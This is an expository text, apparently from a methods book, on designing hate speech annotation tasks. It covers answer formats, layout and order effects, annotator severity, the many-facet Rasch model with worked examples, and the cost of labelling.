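Discussion can save a good answer that a majority vote would discard. If one student recognises an allusion and explains it, the others can change their minds. Some meetings ended with a label that no student had chosen alone. But nobody can reconstruct the final labels from the individual answers, as Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge. A persuasive student could also sway the others without being right. Kennedy and colleagues instead kept the disagreements among thousands of crowd workers and adjusted for them with a statistical model.

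The choice of annotators affects which questions are practical. Ten students with weeks of training can learn how a codebook defines "character assassination", but a crowd worker who will label only 26 comments needs statements that make sense on first reading, such as "this comment is insulting".

The students originally used finer labels for the most serious content: hateful speech, dehumanisation, serious threats and harassment, and threats to democracy. Each was too rare for a classifier to learn, so the researchers merged all four into "hostility". Hostility is still the rarest of the six labels, applying to 2,699 tweets compared with 10,437 for discrimination, and 22,007 tweets have no label. This is despite the researchers having used Google's Perspective classifier to select likely toxic tweets for about 60% of the sample.

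The number of useful dimensions depends on the comments as well as on the questions. A codebook can distinguish dehumanisation from threats, but the distinction is of little use to a classifier trained on only a few hundred examples of each. The most serious categories tend to have the fewest examples, and they are the ones that moderators most need to tell apart. To try to avoid this problem, Kennedy and colleagues used models trained on a pilot set of 4,000 comments to predict how hateful each new comment was, and selected comments aiming for roughly equal numbers at all eight levels.

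### Changing the answer format instead

If yes and no are too crude, a single question with finer answers might be enough. Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Annotating Hate Speech* with 4,000 Italian tweets selected by keywords about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Crowd workers labelled the same tweets in three ways, with at least three people per tweet.

In the first task, annotators said whether the tweet was hate speech. In the second, they rated it on a five-step scale: positive (+1), neutral or unclear (0), negative but polite (−1), insulting or aggressive (−2), and openly inciting hatred, violence or discrimination (−3). The third task used best-worst scaling, in which annotators see four tweets at once and pick the most and least hateful. Each tweet appeared in four different sets. Its score is the share of times annotators picked it as most hateful minus the share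 of times they picked it as least hateful, so it runs from −1 to 1.

The rating scale separated tweets that the yes-or-no labels grouped together. About 16% of tweets were hate speech by majority vote, but only about 27% were neutral or positive on the scale. Half were negative but polite, including one that says migrants always get a seat and never pay. With yes-or-no labels, it gets the same "no" as a tweet recommending an article about the causes of immigration.

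The rating task gave more detail than the yes-or-no task but took workers about twice as long for about the same pay. Best-worst scaling took the longest and cost the most.

Poletto and colleagues then turned all three sets of answers into yes-or-no labels and trained the same simple classifier on each. The two finer formats required a cut-off score. Tweets counted as hateful if they scored below it on the rating scale, where −3 is the most hateful score, or above it in best-worst scaling. The table gives the cut-offs that produced the best result for each format, plus the best-worst cut-off that labelled closest to the same number of tweets hateful as the yes-or-no task. The overall F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes.

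| Format | Tweets counted as hateful | Overall F1 | F1 for hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 635 | 0.627 | 0.354 |
| Rating scale, cut-off −1 | 409 | 0.594 | 0.250 |
| Best-worst, cut-off 0 | 1,782 | 0.644 | 0.599 |
| Best-worst, cut-off 0.5 | 508 | 0.601 | 0.281 |

The researchers conclude that best-worst scaling is the most promising of the three, but the evidence for this is weak. Best-worst scaling scores higher only with cut-offs that count many more tweets as hateful, and a larger class is easier to predict. When 1,782 of the tweets are hateful, a program that called every tweet hateful would get an F1 of about 0.62 for that class, slightly better than the trained classifier. With classes of similar size, the yes-or-no labels did better. Each classifier also had to predict labels from its own format, so the scores measure how predictable the labels are, not whether they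 are correct.

Best-worst scaling also has practical drawbacks. An annotator who sees four harmless tweets still has to call one of them the most hateful, so the scores are relative, and someone has to decide where on the scale hate speech begins. Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) used the method to label workplace bias and warned in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* that it may be impractical in industry.

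A finer format records only how hateful a comment is, while separate questions record what is hateful about it. The five-step scale combines two dimensions, tone and content. The tone of a polite argument for stripping a minority of its rights suggests −1, but its incitement to discrimination suggests −3. Separate questions about insult and incitement would let the annotator record both. The format and the number of questions are therefore largely independent choices, and Kennedy and colleagues used several questions with graded answers.

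### The same tweets in five layouts

Screen layout can change the labels even when the definitions and dimensions stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 3,000 tweets from the Davidson dataset and recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a site that finds participants for online studies. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and could return to the definitions at any time. Participants could label a tweet as both hateful and offensive. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

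| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both labels on one screen; tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C. Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D. All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E. All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

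Layout D produced a quarter more hate speech labels than layout A, or roughly 600 more out of 9,000. The researchers assigned annotators at random and used the same tweets throughout, so differences between the annotators are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across layouts. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha between any two layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60. Some of this disagreement is not due to layout, because two groups of three people would often disagree about a borderline tweet even if they used the same screen. The experiment did not test any layout twice, so it does not show how often this happens.

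To test whether the differences between layouts affected classifiers, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, separately on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and averaged the results of ten runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels that a model gets right. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech and from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language. The model trained on labels from layout A did worst on offensive language.

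These differences are modest. The models' predictions for hate speech also agreed with each other more than the majority labels did, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84, presumably because training evens out some of the noise in individual answers. Models scored higher on hate speech when tested against labels from layout A, whichever layout they had learned from. Training and testing on the same layout gave no advantage. Two published accuracy figures may therefore differ partly because their test labels were collected with different layouts.

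The researchers deliberately included many tweets that the original annotators had disagreed on, about 64% of the 3,000. A sample of ordinary tweets would contain fewer borderline cases, so the layout would probably matter less.

### Why the layout changes the answers

Survey respondents often settle for the first answer that seems good enough instead of weighing all the options, which researchers call satisficing. Layout A made this easy because the hate speech button came first in the list, and an annotator who ticked one box could move on without considering the other. That would explain why this layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues say they should have included a version with the buttons in reverse order, which would have shown how much button position matters.

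They also suggest distinction bias, the tendency to exaggerate the difference between two things when judging them side by side. An annotator who sees both labels together may decide that a crude tweet is "only" offensive. The figures for hate speech fit this idea quite well. They are lowest when the two labels share a screen (26.8%), higher when they are on consecutive screens (28.2% and 29.6%), and highest when annotators go through all the tweets for one label before starting on the other (31.8% and 33.5%).

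Adding a question can change the answers to another. People who are asked only whether a nasty comment is hate speech may say yes because they have no other way to register that it is nasty. Poletto and colleagues suspect that their yes-or-no annotators overused "yes" for this reason. If the builder then adds a question about offensive language, some of those people will answer no to the same hate speech question.

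The yes-or-no question in Measuring Hate Speech may have a similar problem. Kennedy and colleagues list it last, after questions about insult, dehumanisation and genocide. If annotators saw the questions in that order, they had just considered how bad the comment was and much worse things it could have contained. Their answers may differ from those they would have given to that question alone, so the corpus can't provide a clean comparison between asking one question and asking ten.

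Order and shortcuts are easy to confuse, as an earlier experiment shows. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) examined how the structure of a hate speech task affects the labels. Slides about the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), describe 1,007 people labelling 20 Davidson tweets. Some chose among hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen. Others answered a yes-or-no question, and saw a second only if they gave a particular answer to the first. Kern and colleagues quote the resulting shares of hateful and offensive tweets, and the last column is calculated from them.

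| Version | Answer that ended the tweet early | Hate speech | Offensive | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | None | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | Yes, it is hate speech | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | No, it is not offensive | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In both two-question versions, the answer that let annotators skip the second question was more common than its equivalent in the other versions. Annotators may have chosen it to save a click. The structure also contributed, because annotators who were asked about offensive language first and answered no could not then label the tweet hateful.

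The hate speech figures differ by 7.3 percentage points between the two orders. In layouts B and C of the later experiment, where everyone had to answer both questions, reversing the order changed the figure by only 1.4 points. The two experiments used different tweets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the chance to skip a question mattered more than the order.

In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) classes such behaviour as "motivated misreporting", meaning wrong answers that people give to reduce their work or to qualify for a task. In another experiment in the same dissertation, annotators checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer labels when they had to supply the right value for each error they reported. The group filter in Measuring Hate Speech creates a much stronger incentive to misreport than either experiment, because one tick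 can lead to eight or nine further questions.

The order of the comments also matters. Eckman and colleagues report that the same middling tweets got a hate speech label 51% of the time after less hateful tweets and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. This is a contrast effect, in which people judge each comment against what they have just read. The 18-point gap is larger than any layout effect described here, but it comes from a very small set of tweets.

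Beck recommends showing comments in random order, so that the effect doesn't always push the same comment in the same direction. This conflicts with active learning, which saves money by using the classifier, rather than chance, to choose which comments people label next. Kennedy and colleagues went beyond random selection by making sure that every batch covered a range of predicted hatefulness, so nobody judged a moderate insult after reading only threats or only compliments.

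Fatigue seems to be a smaller problem. Beck reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. In layouts D and E, each label was also less common when annotators gave it on their second pass through the tweets. Annotators may look less carefully as they tire, but they may also get used to ugly language, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

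Shuffling the comments spreads fatigue evenly across them, but it doesn't help with a question that always comes last. A builder could shuffle the questions too, at least those that don't depend on earlier answers.

Kern and colleagues did not find a layout that was clearly best. They suspect that layout A is the most widely used because it needs the fewest clicks. They advise varying the layout across annotators, so that no single screen design determines how much of the dataset is labeled hate speech, and documenting the layouts used. This is sensible for a new dataset, but for an existing one it is safer to test a new question on a random half of the annotators before adding it, since the old and new answers may not be comparable.

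### Faults and their signs

Many faults in a questionnaire show up in the answers, so a pilot with a few hundred comments can reveal them before the main budget is spent.

One fault is offering answer options that annotators hardly use or can't tell apart. Fewer than 3% of the tweets in the Italian study fell in the most severe band of the rating scale. Kennedy and colleagues found that, on several questions, annotators didn't distinguish consistently between neighbouring options such as "agree" and "strongly agree". They merged some of these options after collecting the data, which reduced the range of total scores from 0–38 to 0–32. They blame the vague wording and suggest more concrete answers. For violence, these might be "no violence", "approves of violence" and "calls for violence", which describe the comment instead of the strength of the annotator's opinion.

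Another fault is asking near-duplicate questions, which show up as a very high correlation between answers. In Measuring Hate Speech, the answers about violence and genocide correlate at 0.93, and those about insult and respect at 0.89. Among the example comments, average scores for the violence and genocide levels were also close together, as were those for hostility and dehumanisation, and the researchers considered merging each pair of levels. In slides from November 2020, Kennedy and colleagues present a version with six questions instead of ten. Its reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between comments, was 0.92, compared with 0.94 for the full set, so the other four questions added very little to the overall score.

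Questions with overlapping answers can still be useful. Any comment that calls for genocide also calls for violence, but a platform that punishes calls for genocide more severely needs to know which violent comments make them. Asking about both insult and respect is harder to defend, because it is difficult to think of a rule that would need separate answers.

High correlations can also mean that annotators form one overall impression and answer everything to match. A crude form of this is straightlining, where someone picks the same position on every scale. Measuring Hate Speech lists its answer options with the hateful end first for respect and last for insult. This helps to expose straightlining, because a person who always chose the first option would call a comment strongly disrespectful but strongly disagree that it was insulting. Beck suggests asking a small group of annotators to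 explain each answer during a pilot, which would help catch subtler cases by showing whether they had separate reasons for calling a comment insulting and humiliating.

The builder can identify labels that are too rare to learn by counting cases in a pilot. If a pilot of 1,000 comments contains five cases of dehumanisation, a dataset of 40,000 will contain about 200, and only some of those will be available for testing. The builder can search for more such comments, as Kennedy and colleagues did, or merge the label with a related one, preferably before the main round of labelling. Bianchi and colleagues merged afterwards and caution that their students might have labelled tweets differently if the codebook had included "hostility" from the start.

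## Combining the answers and correcting for differences between annotators

If four annotators each answer ten questions about a comment, the dataset's builder has to combine forty answers, across both questions and people, into a label or a score. Some annotators call far more comments hateful than others do, so an average depends partly on who read the comment. Averaging would be enough if annotators differed only by chance.

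### How far annotators differ

The clearest evidence that annotators differ comes from giving them all the same comments. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people judge whether each of 3,000 Italian social media comments on immigration was racist. One annotator labelled 379 comments racist and another labelled 1,575. All ten agreed that 23.8% of the comments were not racist and that 5.2% were, and they split on the other 71%. The ten had similar social backgrounds, so a more varied group might differ even more.

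Annotator severity is how high a person's threshold is for judging a comment hateful. Someone with high severity gives fewer answers that indicate hate, like the annotator who found only 379 racist comments.

Severity seems to depend partly on what annotators think of the people under attack. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. Everyone then labelled the same 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. For every extra point of intelligence that people gave a group on an eight-point scale, they labelled about 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech, or about 23% more between the two ends of the scale. Ratings of warmth made no significant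 difference. Trained annotators had disagreed on these posts, so the effect on ordinary posts is probably smaller.

The same paper reports the opposite pattern among 18 trained research assistants who had labelled 27,665 Gab posts. Their majority labels were less often "hate" when a post mentioned a group associated with competence in English text. The researchers suggest that trained annotators concentrate on the usual targets of hate. But this compares different posts, and people may write fewer hateful posts about those groups.

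Annotators' answers can also vary with their identities. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues studied this in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, 2022). One comment argued that women don't need to be funny because they can get sex without it. Women rated it as more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups mostly agreed that it was not hate speech. If annotators had only been asked whether it was hate speech, the dataset would have missed this difference. For a comment that abused a Black person, however, Black and white annotators differed on the hate speech question as well.

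The researchers then estimated each annotator's severity separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people, using the 4,276 Black and white annotators who had read both. For the median Black annotator, the odds of giving the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when it was white. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. Annotators in both groups varied widely, and most individual differences were not statistically significant, as expected when each person read only 26 comments.

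Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, report that age and personality also affect hate speech judgements, but their study provides little evidence about severity. Their 170 annotators judged only two posts, one hateful and one neutral, against statements such as "This post encourages violence". The age groups differed in how much their answers scattered around the statistical model's predictions, but not detectably in the typical level of their answers, which is where a difference in severity would appear. The older group was also very small, since 143 of the 170 annotators were aged 18 to 33.

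### Simple rules for combining answers

The simplest way to combine the answers to several questions is an "any of these" rule, which counts a comment as hateful if it has at least one of the listed features. This suits a policy that bans features such as calls for violence and dehumanisation separately. It works badly when the features differ in seriousness. In Not Just Hate, the dataset of tweets about immigration, the rule would flag the 45% of tweets with at least one of the six labels. Some of those contain only profanity, while the most serious label, hostility, applies to just 7%.

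An "any of these" rule also accumulates mistakes. Suppose that, for each of six questions, annotators wrongly answer yes on 5% of harmless comments, and the mistakes are independent. About 26% of harmless comments will then get at least one wrong yes.

With several annotators, the order of the steps also matters. Suppose one annotator finds only an insult in a comment, another finds only dehumanisation, and a third finds neither. If the builder takes a majority vote on each question first, neither feature gets a majority and the comment counts as harmless. If the builder first applies the "any of these" rule to each person's answers, the comment counts as hateful by two votes to one.

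A sum keeps more information. After merging some answer options, Kennedy and colleagues could give each set of answers a total from 0 to 32. But several mild features can add up to the same total as one extreme feature, and a plain sum treats every extra point as the same increase in hatefulness. It also doesn't account for who gave the answers.

Annotators can instead discuss each comment until they agree, as the students who labelled Not Just Hate did, but the final label doesn't show whose threshold the group adopted. Sang and Stanton argue that training can similarly raise agreement but lose meaningful differences in how people interpret speech. A builder who wants annotators to discuss comments and also wants to study the annotators should save everyone's first answers before they talk.

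None of these rules corrects for severity. Kennedy and colleagues use a statistical model that does.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published his model for analysing tests in 1960. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. In the late 1980s, John Linacre extended it to tests that people mark by judgement, such as essays, where a pupil's result also depends on the examiner. The extended model is called "many-facet" because each influence on the result is a facet.

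In the hate speech version, the comment takes the pupil's place and the annotator takes the examiner's. For each question, the researchers number the answers so that a higher number always means more hateful. The model then describes how an annotator chooses between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

- p_k is the probability that this annotator gives answer k to this question about this comment, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next less hateful answer. Their ratio gives the odds of the more hateful answer over the less hateful one.
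- θ (theta) is the hatefulness of the comment, which is what the researchers want to know. A higher θ makes hateful answers more likely.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the question. Few comments call for genocide, so that question has a high δ.
- α (alpha) is the severity of the annotator.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of moving from answer k−1 to answer k. It allows the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" to be larger or smaller than the step from "neutral" to "agree".

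The logarithm is natural, and its units are logits. Adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model places comments, questions and annotators on the same logit scale.

The minus sign in front of α is easy to misread. A severe examiner gives low marks, and here a high mark means "more hateful", so a severe annotator seldom calls a comment hateful. In everyday speech, a "severe moderator" would do the opposite. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest reversing the sign and calling the result sensitivity. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use "tendency" for a person's inclination to give hate labels, which also has the opposite sign to α. Because the direction can differ between papers, it helps to check it before comparing their severity estimates.

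### A worked example

Take one yes-or-no question, "Is this hate speech?", with the difficulty of 0.86 that Kennedy and colleagues estimated for it. (Their version also offered "unclear", which this example leaves out.) Take a comment with θ = 1.0 and set τ to 0. For a yes-or-no question, the formula gives the probability of a yes as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ − α − τ))

An annotator of average severity has α = 0, so the expression in brackets is 1.0 − 0.86 = 0.14 and the probability is 0.53. The table also includes a more lenient and a more severe annotator, and it gives the chance that three annotators of the same severity produce a majority for "hateful", which is 3p² − 2p³.

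| Severity (α) | Chance that one annotator says "hateful" | Chance that a majority of three says "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.76 | 85% |
| 0 | 0.53 | 55% |
| +1 | 0.30 | 21% |

The comment and the question are the same in every row. Majority vote makes the effect of severity larger here, because three annotators who lean the same way have no one to balance them. If annotators join a project at random, most groups of three will be mixed, but with thousands of comments, some will go to three lenient annotators and others to three severe ones.

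A spread of two logits is realistic. In the study by Cucco and colleagues, the two most different annotators said yes to 12.6% and 52.5% of the same comments, a difference of about 2.0 in log odds.

The correction reverses the calculation and estimates θ from the answers. Suppose two of three annotators say yes to a comment. The estimate is the value of θ at which the model's expected number of yeses is two out of three, which is 0.55 if all three annotators have α = −1 and 2.55 if all three have α = +1. Majority vote would label the comment hateful in both cases and treat them as equal, while the model gives a much higher score in the second case because those annotators seldom say yes.

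The model also changes how to read disagreement. For the comment in the table, an annotator with α = −1 and another with α = +1 would agree only 40% of the time, even if both followed the model exactly. Kennedy and colleagues therefore care more about whether each annotator is consistent than about whether annotators agree with each other. Their claim that the correction supersedes agreement as a measure of quality is too strong, because annotators who share a misreading can also be perfectly consistent.

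### What happens to the sum

The Rasch model gives harder questions no more weight than easier ones. If the same annotators answer the same questions about two comments and the totals are equal, the comments get the same θ, whichever questions produced the points. A calmly worded call for violence with no insults could therefore score the same as a string of insults with no call for violence. A platform that treats these differently needs the separate answers as well as the score.

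The model adds a conversion from totals to the scale. If an annotator of average severity answered ten yes-or-no questions with the difficulties that Kennedy and colleagues estimated, going from five yeses to six would raise the estimated θ by about 0.65, while going from eight to nine would raise it by about 1.1. The higher total is harder to increase because only the questions about extreme content remain. If the annotator had α = +1 instead, each estimate of θ would be exactly 1 higher.

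When every annotator gives a comment the most hateful answer to every question, the simplest method of estimation produces an infinite score, because a higher score would always fit the answers better. Kennedy and colleagues used weighted likelihood estimation, a modified method that keeps the scores finite.

### Why annotators have to share comments

Suppose one annotator calls 60% of her comments hateful and another calls 30% of his hateful. If they read different comments, she may have a lower threshold or may have read more hateful comments. The formula can't distinguish these explanations because it contains only the difference θ − α. Adding 1 to both his severity and the hatefulness of every comment he read leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

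Having annotators label some of the same comments makes it possible to separate differences between annotators from differences between comments. If two annotators label the same twenty comments and one says yes to more of them, the comments can't be the reason. Two annotators can be compared even if they have no comments in common, as long as a chain of other annotators with shared comments connects them.

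Kennedy and colleagues planned their batches to create such chains. Each annotator got 26 comments, of which 20 were new. The new comments came in groups of four, and each group went into four different batches, so four people read each comment. The other six came from a pool of 70 reference comments, chosen as examples of the different levels of hatefulness, and 500 to 1,200 people rated each of these. (*Rating the Raters* (2026) later used the same 70 to compare language models as annotators.) The researchers checked that the overlapping batches formed one connected network. The repeated comments needed for the correction take up part of the labelling budget.

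### One question is enough for the correction

The correction depends on overlap between annotators, not on the number of questions, so a dataset built on the single question "Is this hate speech?" could also be corrected for differences in annotators' severity. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to a single yes-or-no question, using the 56 posts that all their participants had read. Cucco and colleagues used a related model, also with one yes-or-no question. Their estimates imply that, for a comment of average racism, the chance of a yes ranged from 2% for one annotator to 55% for another.

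*VetScore* (2026) does the same outside content moderation. Annotators rated the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions, and a many-facet Rasch model with one question estimated each claim's harm and each annotator's severity. In that paper, severity means sensitivity to harm, the reverse of its meaning here.

More questions make the estimates more precise. In the yes-or-no model, an answer carries the most information when yes and no are equally likely. Even then, a comment's score based on four answers to one question has a standard error of 1 logit, as large as the gap between neighbouring rows in the worked example. The severity estimate for an annotator who answers one question about 26 comments has a standard error of at least 0.4 logits. Asking ten questions can reduce both errors. Adding annotators per comment can also reduce the error in the comment's score,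 and adding comments per annotator can reduce the error in the annotator's severity. With 3,000 shared comments, as in the Italian study, the standard error of an annotator's severity can be below 0.1 logits.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that one yes-or-no question can't replace their scale. Annotators' agreement on the hate speech question correlated at 0.60 with the final score, so it explained only 36% of the score's variation. Some of the gap may come from the fact that the score corrects for annotators' severity as well as using ten questions, while the yes-or-no measure uses one question without that correction. A fairer test would fit the same model to the yes-or-no answers alone and compare the two sets of scores. The ten-question score would still be better for comparing very hateful comments with each other, because nearly everyone answers yes to the single question for all of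 them.

Correcting for differences between annotators requires each individual answer, with a code for the annotator who gave it. Majority labels, or even vote counts, are not enough. Few builders of single-question datasets release the individual answers with these codes, so others usually can't make the correction.

### Results from Measuring Hate Speech

Kennedy and colleagues estimated these difficulties for their ten questions.

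| Question | Difficulty (δ), in logits |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 |
| Respect | −2.26 |
| Attack or defence | −1.10 |
| Insult | −0.94 |
| Status | −0.51 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.61 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 |
| Hate speech (yes or no) | 0.86 |
| Violence | 2.22 |
| Genocide | 3.11 |

The order is close to what the researchers expected, which is some evidence that the questions measure what they should. The yes-or-no question ranks just above dehumanisation and humiliation. An insult alone is often not enough for a yes. The insult and yes-or-no questions are 1.8 logits apart, so the odds of a hateful answer are roughly six times as high for insult. This comparison is rough because the questions have different answer options.

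The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94, if the model's assumptions hold. Given the scores' standard deviation of about 2 logits, this implies a typical error of about 0.5 logits per comment.

The severity estimates also had a reliability of 0.94, which means that most of the variation in them came from lasting differences between annotators and little from chance. This adds to the evidence that annotators differ in severity, but it does not mean that they agreed.

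The answers to each question were also about as predictable as the model implies. The questions scored between 0.85 and 1.19 on the usual measure of fit, where 1 is ideal and the researchers accepted 0.7 to 1.3.

These figures describe the data after the researchers had fitted the model four times, removing more low-quality annotators and merging answer options as they went. They kept 7,619 of 11,143 annotators, excluding 31.6%. Many of the exclusions were sensible, such as people who answered at random. But the researchers also removed annotators with extreme severity estimates, for whom a correction matters most. The results therefore can't show how well the model handles very lenient or very severe annotators, and the good fit comes partly from removing those who fitted badly.

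The scores also poorly distinguish hostility from dehumanisation, and violence from genocide. Two published examples from the violence and genocide levels score 2.55 and 2.69, a gap of 0.14. The typical error is 0.5, so an ordinary comment's score can't show which of those two levels it belongs to. The separate answers about violence and genocide might show this, although they are also closely correlated.

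### Forty answers are not forty opinions

The model assumes that once it has accounted for the comment, the question and the annotator, the remaining errors are independent. That is doubtful when one person answers ten questions about the same comment. If an annotator misses a joke, the mistake will probably affect the answers about respect, insult, humiliation and most of the others. The model then counts one misunderstanding as several separate pieces of evidence that the comment is hateful.

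This can make the reliability look higher than it is. Suppose the errors in one person's ten answers about a comment have a correlation of 0.3 with each other (an invented figure). The ten answers then contain about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and a reported reliability of 0.94 would fall to roughly 0.81. Nobody has published the real correlation for this corpus, so the true reliability could be higher or lower than 0.81.

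Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say a rater bundle model, which treats the answers one person gives about one comment as a connected set, would estimate reliability more accurately, and they list it as future work. Until someone fits that model, 0.94 is best read as an upper estimate.

A single yes-or-no question doesn't have this problem, because each annotator gives only one answer per comment. Its reliability may be lower, but the calculation is easier to trust.

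### One scale may not fit everyone

The Rasch model gives each annotator one severity for all comments. The results on race suggest that this is too simple, because a person's threshold can depend on who the target is. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore add a term that raises or lowers an annotator's severity for each target group. In another version, this term depends on the annotator's race and the target's race, so the model needs less data from each person. In that analysis, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were all significantly more inclined to give answers that rated a comment as hateful when it was about their own group.

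The size of the effect matters when deciding whether to add such a term. Multiplying the odds by 1.42 would raise the chance of a hateful answer from 50% to about 59%. In the worked example, a difference of two logits in severity raised the chance from 30% to 76%. An annotator's general threshold can therefore matter much more than the typical effect of shared identity. But the identity effect is harder to remove, and if most annotators come from outside a group, it pushes the scores of all comments about that group in one direction.

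The separate estimates for Black and white targets also have a weakness. The researchers kept the question difficulties the same in both analyses, but that doesn't determine how to divide θ − α between comments and annotators. In one of the two analyses, you could add the same amount to every annotator's severity and every comment's hatefulness, and the predicted answers would stay the same. The contrast between 1.42 and 0.97 is therefore more trustworthy than either number alone.

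Annotators may also disagree about what makes a comment worse, and adjusting thresholds cannot fix that. The model of Cucco and colleagues sorts annotators into groups, each with its own scale, and estimates the number of groups from the answers. It put six of their ten annotators in one group and four in another. The two scales had a correlation of 0.60, so the groups ranked many comments similarly, but far from all. The groups differed most on comments that mixed political opinion with hints of hostility. A single θ for such a comment would be a compromise between the two groups' views.

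Their model also lets annotators differ in how closely their answers follow the scale. The Rasch model doesn't, which is partly why Kennedy and colleagues chose it. If one person's answers change more sharply with hatefulness than another's, the first can be more lenient about very hateful comments and more severe about mild ones. Neither is then more severe overall, so a single α for each person can't describe how their severity differs. This makes the Rasch assumption desirable but isn't evidence that it holds.

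The Italian result is suggestive, but it depends on ten annotators, and the paper doesn't compare the two-scale model's fit with a single-scale model's. In Measuring Hate Speech, the evidence for separate scales is mixed. For comments about Black or white people, Krippendorff's alpha on the yes-or-no question was 0.65 among Black annotators and 0.69 among white annotators, but 0.54 among all annotators. That would make sense if each group had its own standard, but on the question about status, agreement was highest among all annotators together.

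Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, looked for differences between white annotators and annotators of colour in the kinds of language that went with high hate scores, using 44,813 sets of answers about comments on people of colour from the same corpus. The groups differed reliably, but the difference explained only 1.9% of the variation that remained after accounting for what they shared. This is some reassurance that one scale is a fair approximation. The 1.9% figure may understate the difference, though, because the outcome appears to be the corpus's hate speech score. In the model of Kennedy and colleagues, that score is the same for everyone who read a comment and already corrects for how severe each annotator is.

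Before relying on one scale, a builder can check for this problem by fitting the model separately to two groups of annotators who read the same comments and seeing whether the comments come out in the same order. If they don't, publishing a score for each group is more honest than publishing an average.

### Whose threshold becomes the standard

The answers show only how annotators differ in severity, so someone has to choose the zero point, and the natural choice is the average annotator in the project. The corrected score then describes how hateful a comment would seem to that person, and it changes if the pool of annotators changes. The model can't detect when all the annotators are too lenient by the same amount, and it doesn't remove a bias they share. Kennedy and colleagues mention the risk that annotators rate comments in a racial dialect as more disrespectful. Detecting this requires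 a separate test of whether the question works differently for those comments.

Kennedy and colleagues describe severity as bias and the corrected scores as "debiased". Sachdeva and colleagues, who include Kennedy, later rejected the word "bias" because it implies that there is a correct answer from which annotators deviate. Suppose an annotator gives many hateful answers because she recognises insults that others miss. The model gives her a low α, so her next yes raises a comment's score less than somebody else's would. The correction would then discount her knowledge as well as her threshold for calling a comment hateful.

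That is acceptable if a platform wants everyone to apply one rulebook, because a different threshold is then a mistake. Researchers who study people's opinions can still use the model, but they should publish the severities as well as the scores. They can also choose another standard, for instance by calculating how a comment would look to a typical member of the group it attacks, if enough members of that group took part.

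Minority annotators are more sensitive to comments about their own groups. Sachdeva and colleagues propose interventions that bring annotators from the majority up to the same sensitivity. They want to avoid relying on minority annotators to label these comments, and they think the interventions could be more sustainable.

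## Pricing the labels: more questions, more annotators or more comments

The shared comments that make a severity correction possible add to the cost of a dataset, as does every question after the first. On a fixed budget, adding either means labelling fewer comments.

### The cost formula

When one annotator reads one comment and answers the questions about it, the result is one set of answers. The bill for a dataset is roughly:

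cost = comments × annotators per comment × (reading time + questions × answering time) × wage × (1 + overlap) × (1 + platform fee) + training

Overlap is the number of repeated comments per new comment. In Measuring Hate Speech, annotators read 6 reference comments for every 20 new ones, so the overlap was 0.3. The platform fee goes to the site that supplies the annotators. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid a 33.3% fee to hire people through Prolific to label German TikTok comments for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. Training covers the builder's one-time costs, such as a qualification test or the hours annotators spend learning the rules.

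Suppose reading a comment takes 10 seconds, each answer takes 4 seconds and the wage is $12 an hour (all invented figures). Each comment then takes an annotator 14 seconds with one question and 50 seconds with ten, so ten questions cost about 3.6 times as much as one. With four annotators per comment, an overlap of 0.3 and a fee of a third, 10,000 comments cost about $3,200 with one question and $11,600 with ten, not counting training.

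Longer comments make extra questions relatively cheaper. If reading takes a minute, ten questions cost only 1.6 times as much as one.

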